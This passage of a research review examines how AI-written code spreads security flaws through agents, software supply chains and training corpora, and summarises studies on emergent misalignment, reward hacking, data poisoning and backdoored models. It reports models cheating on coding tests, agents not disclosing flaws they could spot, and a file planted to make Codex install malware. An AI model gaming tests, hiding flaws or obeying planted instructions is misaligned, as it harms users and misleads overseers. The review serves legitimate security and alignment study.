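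The baseline flaw rate was about 45%. Showing models vulnerable examples raised the rate at which they reproduced flaws by only 1.0% to 5.5%, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Repaired examples didn't protect against flaws. Explicitly telling the models to imitate the example made little difference.

Wu and colleagues describe this as resilience, but their test could have missed a moderate effect. With 200 functions in each group and a flaw rate near 45%, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the groups by about five percentage points. On average, each model reproduced 48 flaws only after seeing the vulnerable version and 31 only after seeing the repaired one. The researchers call this symmetrical, but the difference is in the direction copying would produce. Seeing one vulnerable example probably has a small effect or none.

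Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with secure code instead. They had GPT-4o repeatedly "improve" ten C and Java programs, feeding each answer into the next request with no person checking it. The requests asked for more speed, more features, better security or just better code. Running each kind of request for ten rounds on each program produced 400 versions.

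Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds of revision. The original programs had no known flaws, so the increase is presumably measured from the first round to the fifth. Over all ten rounds, requests for features led to the most flaws (158), followed by requests for speed (124), vague improvement (67) and security (38). One program began with parameterised database queries. GPT-4o removed the parameters in round two of the vague requests, and by round four it was building queries by joining pieces of text.

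The two results are compatible. Wu and colleagues measured how much a flawed example adds to the flaws a model would write anyway, while Shukla and colleagues measured how flaws build up when a model keeps rewriting a program, which requires no copying. If each rewrite has a 5% chance of adding a flaw and nobody removes any, about 40% of programs (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will have at least one after ten rewrites.

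In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran 96 such sequences with GPT-4o, and 43.7% ended with more flaws than they started with. Among sequences with explicit requests for better security, 28.6% did. The team also tried rejecting any change that raised new static-analysis alerts. With this rule, the model weakened the program's defences without triggering an alert, for example by deleting an input check, in 20.8% of sequences, up from 12.5%. Even if each group had 96 sequences, the increase would be from 12 to 20, which could be chance. The result still shows that a scanner can miss the removal of a protection.

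Repeated revision can also make code safer. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), a test of five code models, the share of secure answers rose from 70.7% to 79.4% over three rounds of self-review, with most of the gain in the first round. The starting point may explain much of the contrast with Shukla and colleagues. About 30% of the first drafts in the Reflexion test were insecure, so the review had plenty to fix, whereas revising programs that all start out secure can't make them any more secure and may introduce flaws.

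### What happens inside whole projects

Those experiments mostly used older models, and a model that sees only one function has little to copy. A coding agent, by contrast, explores a project and finds similar code to follow. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, published in November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich tested this behavior in newer agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

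For each of 20 tasks, the researchers removed code from a real C or C++ project at the site of a known memory-safety flaw and asked an AI agent to fill the gap. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check in one version of each task but not in the other. The researchers then built the program and ran it on an input known to trigger the flaw.

GPT-5.6 Sol's answers passed 91% of the time when there was secure code nearby and 42% of the time when the nearby code was insecure. Across five models, the average gap was 35.4 percentage points and the smallest was 25.

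This effect is much larger than the one Wu and colleagues found, probably because the agents had to study the surrounding project to complete the task. In a second ETH experiment, agents built a new web application beside finished applications that they didn't need. Compared with having no neighbouring applications, insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Neighbours whose flaws couldn't occur in the new application made little difference, so agents seem to copy a flaw mainly when it is relevant to the task.

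The researchers chose places where a serious mistake was possible and similar code existed, then edited that similar code to create the contrast, so the 35-point gap isn't an estimate of everyday risk. They also had no neutral version of the C and C++ projects, so some of the gap may come from good examples helping rather than bad ones hurting.

Instructions changed the size of the effect but didn't remove it. When the researchers told agents to follow the project's existing style, a common request, the gap grew to 39–55 points. Warning agents not to copy bugs or reminding them about security shrank it to 11–32 points.

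The agents often knew enough to avoid these flaws. When researchers asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. But they rarely warned the user unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 12% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A review after the agent finishes could therefore catch many copied flaws with little extra work.

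When asked why they wrote the code that way, the agents pointed to similar vulnerable code in 76.5% of cases. A model may be wrong about why it made a choice, so the comparison between the two versions of each project is stronger evidence of copying.

Copying could let flaws multiply within a project without any training. If one agent copies an unsafe query and a maintainer accepts it, the next agent finds two examples instead of one. In the web-application tests, where agents had instructions to follow the existing style, the effect grew as the number of neighbours rose from one to five. But the researchers studied only single steps, so it is unknown whether real projects deteriorate this way over many changes, or whether reviews and repairs keep up.

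### When attackers get into the software underneath

LiteLLM, the gateway with the SQL injection flaw, suffered a separate attack in March 2026 that began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner. According to Akamai (2026), attackers exploited a misconfigured automated workflow to steal an access token from Trivy, then used the token to insert malicious code into the scanner.

LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy to look for vulnerabilities. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names three mistakes that let attackers in through this check: the system didn't specify a fixed version of Trivy, all of its steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. On 24 March the attackers used those credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff explain that the new code searched machines for cloud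 keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to the attackers.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes between their upload and the registry blocking them. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer window is more plausible, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be about 3,000 a minute, while LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 a minute across all versions. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the count doesn't show how many machines ran the malware.

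Some victims may not have known that they used LiteLLM. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) notes that installing an agent framework such as DSPy or CrewAI can also install LiteLLM as a dependency. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. LiteLLM's own container image, which specified exact versions, was unaffected. Waiting three days before installing new releases, which PyPI gives as an example setting, would also have kept out both malicious releases.

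The attack also reached Mercor, a supplier of training data that works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. A hacking group claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, but it is unclear how. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Nolan describes possible theft, not tampering, but an intruder who can read training data might also be able to alter it, and flaws in live software could then affect later models.

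Attackers hit other AI tools later in the year. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, describes two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building agents. They stole cloud and GitHub credentials whenever Python started, even if the victim never ran an agent. PyPI no longer offers either release, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026).

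On 29 October, attackers placed a modified copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the copy was available for about 11 hours and exposed up to 5,000 developers. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that it gathered information about the victim's computer and tried to open a connection for remote access. Anthropic's official copies were unaffected.

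The security company Forever Security found a text file in a Downloads folder whose instructions were meant to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious package. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes this as an attempt, not a successful break-in.

The table separates cases where AI-written material introduced the problem from cases that only show that AI infrastructure is a target. It includes three cases from earlier sections.

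| Case | Immediate cause | Did AI-written material cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious LiteLLM releases | Stolen publishing credentials | Not among the causes LiteLLM names |
| LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw | Unsafe database query | Unknown |
| Microsoft's agent framework | Malicious releases | No evidence that it did |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace | Stolen credentials | No evidence that it did |
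| Instruction file aimed at Codex | Text planted for the agent | No evidence that it did |
| Flaws in the AI agent OpenClaw | Mistakes in its own code | Yes, in about 20 confirmed cases |
| The invented package react-codeshift | AI-written instructions for agents | Yes, but a researcher registered the name harmlessly |

The two clearest examples of AI-written material creating a weakness are a set of disclosed flaws and a harmless experiment. The large break-ins came from stolen credentials and weak release systems, and could have happened even if people had written all the software.

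AI-written code is becoming more common in the packages that agents run. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined commits to 5,682 repositories behind the most heavily used packages. The share of commits with declared AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Even allowing for undeclared AI help, the July share is far below the share of GitHub pull requests that agents start, which suggests that AI code has been slower to reach the most important shared packages.

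### Leaked keys and what they open

Attackers can use published secrets, such as access keys, to get into software without breaking in. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, up 34% from the year before. But the number of commits grew by 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

Commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. These rates appear to be the number of secrets divided by the number of commits, since 28.65 million secrets in 1.94 billion commits is also about 1.5%.

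The gap doesn't prove that Claude Code caused the extra leaks. Its users may be less experienced or build more programs that need keys, and its commits may be larger. In its press release, GitGuardian (2026) notes that inexperienced developers may ignore an AI tool's warnings or tell it to include a secret. A fairer test would compare similar changes by the same programmers with and without the tool.

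Leaks of credentials for AI services rose 81% to 1,275,105, faster than the total. An AI-service key works like a password that a program uses to log in. Anyone who has it can usually send requests in the owner's name and at the owner's expense. Depending on the provider and the key's permissions, a thief may also be able to read uploaded files or stored conversations, or use the owner's customised models. The key doesn't normally expose the model's weights. A gateway's master key can be more dangerous because it may give access to several providers.

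A stolen credential can also lead to more credentials. In the Cursor case, the attackers used the first credential to reach internal data, which contained a second one that let them change the marketplace. Accounts differ on what the first credential was. Rojas calls it a Fireworks AI access key, while Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026) describes a credential provided to Fireworks AI, a supplier. If the second description is right, the credential may have given far broader access than an ordinary key for calling a model.

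Agents' configuration files are another source of leaks. Many agents connect to tools and databases through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Popular guides often include a step for putting keys directly into these files, so a person or agent can create a leak by following the guide correctly.

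Private code is even more likely to contain secrets. About 32% of the internal repositories that GitGuardian examined contained at least one, compared with 5.6% of public ones. A company that gives an agent access to all its internal code may also give it passwords that nobody intended to share.

Deleting a leaked key from the code doesn't stop it working, because copies remain in the project's history and someone may already have saved it. The owner has to cancel the key and issue a new one, which can break every program that still uses the old one. Of the working secrets GitGuardian found in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026.

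## Whether AI-written code enters training data and what it teaches

Code on GitHub can also affect AI systems that never run or open it, because developers collect public code to train new models. For example, Hugging Face's free dataset The Stack v3 draws on 224 million GitHub repositories. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, a collection like this includes substantial amounts of code that AI models wrote or helped write. Nobody knows the exact share, because most AI-written code is unlabeled and detectors make too many mistakes.

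AI-written code enters training data, but it is less certain that its flaws get past the filters or that they make the next model worse at security.

### How a file gets into a training corpus

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to write a small online shop and publishes the code on GitHub. One file, `login.py`, pastes the visitor's name into a database query. The file works, is readable and has helpful comments.

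Hugging Face's crawler downloaded one snapshot of each repository's main branch and finished on 7 August 2025. It skipped binary files, files over 5 megabytes, and forks (copies of other people's projects) with fewer than five stars. An original project needed no stars, so the crawler would include a shop like the student's. The crawl ended before the 2026 surge in agents' pull requests, so the next edition will probably contain a much larger share of AI-written code.

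A program then checks copyright by looking for licence files and applying each licence it finds to everything in the same folder and its subfolders. According to Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, the team excluded files with restrictive licences but kept those for which it found no licence. The kept files include code from the many beginners who never add one.

The team then removed near-duplicates using MinHash, which reduces each file to a short signature and compares signatures to estimate how much text two files share. The team grouped files that overlapped by at least 70% and kept one file per group, from the repository with the most stars. Simple rules removed files with very long lines, little alphabetic text, large blocks of encoded data or a marker of automatic generation. Finally, a model trained to find personal information replaced names, emails, passwords and keys with placeholders.

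The resulting training set has about 4.9 trillion tokens, up from 550 billion in the previous version. This ninefold growth doesn't measure the rise of AI-written code, because the team also changed how it collected files and fixed a bug that had discarded too many of them. *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes much the same sequence of steps as common practice in other code corpora.

Companies that train models may also score files for quality and weight datasets by setting how much of each training stage comes from each one. In *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, one code dataset made up none of the first stage, 4% of the second and 10% of the third. A flaw in a heavily weighted dataset will have more influence than the same flaw elsewhere.

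### Why tidy insecure code gets through

The Stack v3 pipeline does not check code for vulnerabilities. It replaces leaked keys with placeholders, so a model can't memorise those keys, but the unsafe query in `login.py` passes every check.

Quality scoring may even favour AI-written code. *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes a pipeline that first discards files with syntax errors. ByteDance then had an older chatbot, DeepSeek-V2-Chat, rate about 222,000 files for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. It trained a small model to imitate those ratings, used that model to score the whole GitHub collection, and dropped roughly the lowest 10%.

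The rating instructions, which the report prints in full, don't mention security. They reward comments, sensible names, short functions and consistent formatting, which chatbots usually provide, so `login.py` could easily outscore a secure but messy file. The instructions also call for code without logical errors, so a rater that happened to notice the injection flaw might mark `login.py` down.

The filter's scoring rules also give zero to automatically generated code with a comment such as "generated by Django", a web framework. A rater might apply that rule to a file that credits ChatGPT. The filter would then remove labelled AI-written code and keep the unlabelled code.

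Removing duplicates has mixed effects. If thousands of students publish nearly the same flawed `login.py`, the corpus will contain only one copy, which limits how often a model trains on the flaw. But MinHash compares whole files. Two 200-line files that share a 20-line login function overlap by only about 5%, so both remain, as would a thousand other files with the same function. A flawed file and its repaired version may differ by a single line and end up in the same group, where only one is kept, based on stars rather than security. This helps if the popular project has fixed the flaw and its imitators haven't.

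*Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) looked for known flaws in the previous version of the dataset by checking each file's later history. Newer versions existed for 17% of the files, and about 17% of those newer versions fixed bugs. Even after cleaning and deduplication, the dataset contained files vulnerable to 6,947 known CVEs.

That figure counts CVEs, not files, and it relies on the messages programmers wrote when changing the code. If a message mentioned a security fix, the researchers treated the earlier version of every changed file as vulnerable, including files the fix may have touched only incidentally. The method also misses flaws that nobody has repaired. About 58% of the files had never changed since their creation, so the method could not flag them.

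If a corpus includes every past version of a file, deduplication could also discard a version with a security fix and keep one from before it. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, ran a widely used deduplication script on the full histories of 306 randomly chosen repositories and some older, larger ones. The script kept one of the many near-identical versions of each file without regard to date, so the current version survived for only 40% to 52% of files. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest beforehand raised the figure to 94% with almost no extra work. Chopra didn't count vulnerabilities and knew of no published corpus built by applying the script across versions.

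The Seed-Coder team also collected 74 million commits, which, like the Qwen Team's pull requests, can show a flaw next to its fix. The team used only repositories with at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of activity, so it would have excluded the student's shop.

### AI-written code that developers add on purpose

Like the Qwen Team, other developers deliberately add AI-written material to their corpora. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a code corpus that combines real files from GitHub with synthetic examples. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the developers had a model rewrite GitHub functions and files to be clearer and better documented without changing their meaning, and kept the results that scored above 7 for quality. A faithful rewrite of `login.py` would keep the unsafe query and document it better. A more capable model might fix the query, depending on its instructions.

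All these reports come from developers of open models. *Seed-Coder* notes that the makers of the most advanced closed models "have disclosed very little about their training data". Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025), for example, lists broad categories such as public web data and data Anthropic generated itself, but doesn't break down the code. Even companies that publish a model's weights may keep its training data secret. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash Outshines Pro, The Biggest GitHub Crawl Yet*, another article in The Batch, lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash's training data and knowledge cutoff as undisclosed, though anyone can download the model.

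Outsiders can't tell whether the leading laboratories scan their training code for vulnerabilities. The laboratories have the tools to do it and good commercial reasons to want secure output, so their pipelines may not have the gaps found in open ones.

### What models learn from insecure code

Much of the evidence that models learn flaws from public code is indirect. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) studied path traversal, a flaw common on GitHub that lets visitors to a web server read files outside the public folder. When the researchers asked popular chatbots for this kind of code, 76 of 80 answers had the flaw. When they asked for secure code from the start, 56 of 80 still had it. The researchers conclude that the chatbots learned the pattern from its many copies online. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it by removing the pattern from the training data.

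In a small experiment in November 2025, Xia and Alalfi ran Bandit, a static analysis tool, on 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of GitHub code that dates from 2019. Bandit flagged 6,965 functions, or about 6%, while the researchers had expected 10% to 15%. They then trained two copies of CodeT5, a small older model, one on all the functions and the other on the 106,846 that Bandit had not flagged. They gave both copies five requests for code in which a mistake could be dangerous.

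Neither model produced working code for encrypting text, running a shell command or evaluating an expression. For the shell command, one model repeated the same two lines 54 times. Both models loaded data from a file safely. They differed only on the database request, where the model trained on everything pasted the username into the query and the model trained on filtered code used placeholders.

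Neither query worked as written. The safer function also never read the query's result, so it couldn't tell whether the user existed. Xia and Alalfi made each request three times, but the models returned identical output each time, so the whole finding rests on one difference between two pieces of broken code. The researchers call the improvement marginal.

*Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, March 2025) had already reported a much stronger test. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 4.4 million Python functions, and a second copy on the same set without the functions that the scanner Semgrep had flagged as low-quality or found syntactically wrong. They then gave both copies the same 551,641 functions to write.

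| Result | Trained on all functions | Trained on cleaned functions |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with a quality problem | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Problems of all kinds | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security problems (calculated from the reported shares) | about 5,030 | about 2,760 |
| Tasks solved on a standard programming test | 51% | 50% |

Most of the problems concerned maintenance or good practice, not security. Security problems fell by about 45%, compared with 69% for problems of all kinds. In one example, the first model used MD5, a hashing method that is no longer secure, and the second used SHA-256. The cleaning had no significant effect on results in the test of working code, which suggests that a filter like this can reduce problems without making the code less likely to work.

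More than half of the security problems remained, possibly because DeepSeek-Coder had already learned from 2 trillion tokens that the researchers couldn't clean. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because Semgrep both selected the training data and judged the output. The second model could have learned to avoid the patterns Semgrep recognises while still making mistakes that Semgrep misses. The researchers checked 400 alerts by hand and confirmed nearly 98% of them, so false alarms were rare, but this check didn't measure how many flaws went undetected.

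About one in five flagged functions in the training set had a security problem, or roughly 1% of the whole set. Xia and Alalfi's figure is higher, at 6%, partly because the two studies classify problems differently. Xia and Alalfi count a web request with no time limit as a vulnerability, while the other study counts it only as a lapse in good practice.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what one round of training on AI-written code might do. The model produced 0.91 security problems per 100 functions when about 1% of its training functions were insecure, and 0.50 when the training data had none that Semgrep could detect. Suppose AI writes a fifth of a future corpus and its functions are insecure twice as often as the rest. The insecure share would rise from 1% to 1.2%. If the relationship is linear, the next model would produce about 0.99 problems per 100 functions, or 9% more. If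 AI-written code is no less secure than the code around it, there would be no increase.

The relationship may be steeper when the data is worse. Improta and colleagues cite an experiment by Cotroneo and colleagues in which vulnerabilities in the output grew more than proportionally as the researchers added vulnerable training examples. That experiment used fewer than 700 functions and simulated an attack, so it is weak evidence about a large corpus with scattered mistakes. The two filtering studies also used functions written almost entirely by people, because the collections date from 2019 and 2022. These studies support the claim that insecure training code produces insecure output, but they don't test whether AI's mistakes are easier or harder to learn than people's.

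AI-written code can also make a model more secure if it is checked first. For *Secure-Instruct*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write secure examples covering 44 types of flaw, and kept only code that passed two separate scanners. This produced 15,600 examples, whereas an earlier project that searched 145 million commits for real security repairs found 465 usable ones.

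Fine-tuning with the new method raised the share of secure answers from four small models by an average of 28.5% in relative terms. One of the scanners that filtered the training examples also scored this test, which could have inflated the result. But the models also improved on a benchmark that runs the code to check whether it is both correct and secure, where the success rate rose by a relative 46% for Mistral-7B and 157% for CodeLlama-7B. These models are old and had plenty of room to improve, so newer ones might gain less.

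*SecPI* (2026) similarly uses AI-written reasoning. Its pipeline selects ordinary coding problems whose solutions could contain a vulnerability, has a teacher model write the security reasoning, and trains another model to reason the same way.

### When insecure code changes other behaviour

Fine-tuning on insecure code can change how a model behaves in conversations that have nothing to do with programming. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. When asked unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or acted deceptively. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or values, while the original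 GPT-4o gave no such answers.

In the most informative control, the insecure code stayed the same but the user asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security. Models fine-tuned on these conversations showed almost no misalignment, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The most likely explanation is that the original examples showed an assistant quietly harming someone who trusted it, and the model learned to behave that way in general.

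Other teams have since reproduced the effect without insecure code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues did so in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI team linked the effect to a pattern of internal activity that resembles a "toxic persona", and found that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it.

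In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic found a related effect in conditions closer to real training. A model that learned to cheat on coding tests also became misaligned in other ways. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but the wider misalignment mostly disappeared. As in the classroom control, the wider misalignment seems to have depended more on what the cheating meant in context than on the cheating itself.

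Accidental flaws in a pretraining corpus differ from the training data in the main experiment by Betley and colleagues. Every example in that experiment was insecure, compared with about 1% of the functions that Improta and colleagues collected. A file on GitHub usually doesn't include a trusting user, and a careless query looks like a mistake rather than a betrayal. Developers also train models for good behaviour after pretraining, whereas Betley and colleagues tested their model straight after the harmful training. Today's chatbots have presumably all learned from large amounts of insecure public code but don't generally behave like that model, which is good evidence that ordinary flaws, at their present frequency, don't cause broad misalignment.

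Fine-tuning data that models write for other models deserves more caution. It has the same format as the examples in the experiment: a user asks for ordinary code and an assistant answers, sometimes with a security flaw it doesn't mention. Developers who check only whether the code works could collect many flawed answers without noticing. It is uncertain what share of insecure answers would be enough to affect a model's general behaviour.

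### Flaws that attackers plant

In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a training corpus to make a model misbehave. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reviews several experiments on code models. In one, a handful of crafted files led a code-completion model to suggest insecure code, and the researchers could aim the effect at a particular project. In another, by Hubinger and colleagues, a model trained to insert vulnerabilities under a certain condition kept doing so after safety training.

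*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. This suggests that attackers do not need to supply a fixed share of the corpus, which would become harder as corpora grow. The planted behaviour was simple, with the model producing nonsense whenever it was given a particular phrase. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the result holds for the biggest models or for subtler behaviour, such as writing code with a hidden flaw.

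This result doesn't mean that a few hundred copies of `login.py` would teach a model to write unsafe queries. An attacker can choose a trigger phrase that is rare elsewhere, so the clean data doesn't conflict with the planted examples. But database queries appear in a vast number of files, and the model learns from the balance between the unsafe queries and the many safe ones. A small number of accidental flaws might have a comparable influence only where examples are scarce. If most of the published code for a new library came from one AI model and contained the same mistake, later models would have little else to learn from.

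Security scanning is also a weaker defence against poisoning than against accidental flaws. A scanner can remove many accidental flaws because nobody tried to hide them. An attacker can make planted code look clean, and quality filters that favour tidy code will let it through. Hugging Face warns that The Stack v3 may contain malicious code despite the filtering.

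## What happens when code models train on their own output repeatedly

Insecure code compounds only if training on flawed code makes a model write more of it, and that effect persists or grows when a second model learns from the first one's output, a third from the second's, and so on. Researchers have run loops of this kind, but they measured whether the models still wrote good text or working programs, not whether the programs were secure.

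### How models lose rare material

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two stages of model collapse. Models lose rare material in early collapse, and by late collapse their output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

When code models train repeatedly on their own output, chance alone can eliminate unusual methods. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 solutions to a task and only one uses an unusual method. A model that copies the proportions perfectly will use that method one time in 1,000 on average. If it writes 1,000 new solutions, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them uses the method, and a model trained only on those solutions cannot learn it. After enough generations, only one method is left. Real models also introduce errors, because a network may be too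 simple to represent the data or its training may be imperfect.

This process doesn't favour insecure code over secure code. If 6% of the database queries in a corpus are unsafe, a model that copies without bias will keep the share at 6% on average, though it will vary randomly in each generation. Eventually all the queries will follow one pattern, with a 6% chance that it is the unsafe one. Loss of variety therefore tends to remove the rarer pattern, which improves security where most published code is safe and weakens it where the safe way is unusual.

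To test the idea on language, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, had it continue every passage, and fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. The first model scored 34, meaning it was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Later generations did noticeably worse when they saw none of the original text, but only slightly worse when each generation also trained on a random 10% of it. The decline may have a limit even without the original text. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in an earlier version of this experiment, perplexity rose, fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

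### Adding new data to the old

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether keeping old data prevents collapse. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories over several rounds. When each model's stories replaced the previous set, the error on held-out stories rose from round to round. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the result shows the value of keeping the original data even when models wrote it.

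The team also proved a limit for linear models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If each round replaces the data, it adds about the same amount of squared error, E, so the total after n rounds is n × E and grows forever. If the data accumulates, the new material in round i makes up only 1/i of the total. Its noise shifts the model by 1/i as much and adds only E/i² of squared error:

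total error = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≤ E × π²/6 ≈ 1.64 × E

The error never exceeds 1.64 times its starting value, no matter how many rounds follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this limit to a wide family of statistical models. A larger dataset isn't enough by itself to limit the error. If the data grows just as fast but consists only of the latest model's output, round i adds E/i, where E is the starting error, and the total grows without limit.

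*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that mixing real and synthetic data still harms a model unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Although this appears to contradict the previous result, both can be right because they address different questions. *Strong Model Collapse* compares datasets of the same total size, so it shows that synthetic data is a poor substitute for real data, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the damage keeps growing. Schaeffer and colleagues describe two teams disagreeing over a single graph, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, and the other took it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

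A limit on average error is less reassuring about security, because a model can still lose rare knowledge. In another of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, a face-generating model trained on accumulated data kept broad features but stopped producing details such as glasses. Average error could also stay stable while common flaws slowly increased, because an unsafe query is about as easy to predict as a safe one.

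### Code models trained on their own output

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) repeated the language experiment with code. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 50,000 Python samples. The model then wrote a synthetic set of the same size, and they trained the next model only on that set. They continued this process for ten generations.

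The team then used the original fine-tuned model to score the code from every generation. Average perplexity and its spread both rose, meaning that later code was, on average, harder for the original model to predict. Unusual code isn't necessarily broken or insecure. The researchers warn that degraded models may introduce subtle bugs and vulnerabilities, which is plausible, but they did not scan the code for vulnerabilities or test whether it worked. The experiment also used the replacement set-up, the harshest version of the loop.

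Song and colleagues tested whether programs still worked, and compared several ways of filtering them. They used four open models: SantaCoder, StarCoder2-3B, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and Code Llama-7B. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs in response to a fixed set of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selection for 3,000 steps. They compared five rules:

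- **No filter** keeps everything.
- **Compile** keeps programs that Python can compile, which means they have no syntax errors.
- **Quality** keeps programs of at least 50 tokens without too much repetition.
- **Perplexity** has the model score 20,000 of its own programs and keeps the quarter it finds most predictable.
- **Binary** has the model judge whether each of 20,000 programs is "good" or "bad", and keeps the quarter with the best scores.

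The compile and quality filters are external because their rules stay the same as the model changes. The perplexity and binary filters are self-filters. The table shows the share of the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval+ that each model solved before the loop and after five rounds.

| Model | Start | No filter | Compile | Quality | Perplexity | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 10.4% |
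| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 8.5% | 9.2% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 11.0% | 13.4% | 15.9% |

Every model got much worse under every filtering rule. Qwen2.5-Coder fell from solving 61 of the 164 problems to 7 with no filter, 16 with the compile filter and 20 with the binary self-filter. On the harder problems of a third benchmark, LiveCodeBench, its score fell from 23.8% to below 1% with every filter.

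The ranking of the filters is much less certain. The binary self-filter finished highest on HumanEval+ for three of the four models, which fits poorly with the paper's recommendation of external checks. On MBPP+, a second set of basic Python problems, SantaCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder did best with an external filter, while StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no filter.

The ranking of the filtering options also changed from round to round. After one round, Qwen2.5-Coder did best by far on HumanEval+ with no filter, scoring 26.2% against 12.2% with the compile filter. The binary self-filter was behind both after four rounds, at 8.5%, but led after five.

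Much of this movement could be chance. Song and colleagues ran each loop once. They state that they sampled 200 answers per problem, which would give precise averages, but the HumanEval+ scores in their tables all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 164, as they would with one answer per problem. If they sampled only one, the four-problem gap between the compile filter and the binary self-filter on Qwen2.5-Coder could easily be chance. The fall from 61 problems to 20 or fewer is far too large to be chance.

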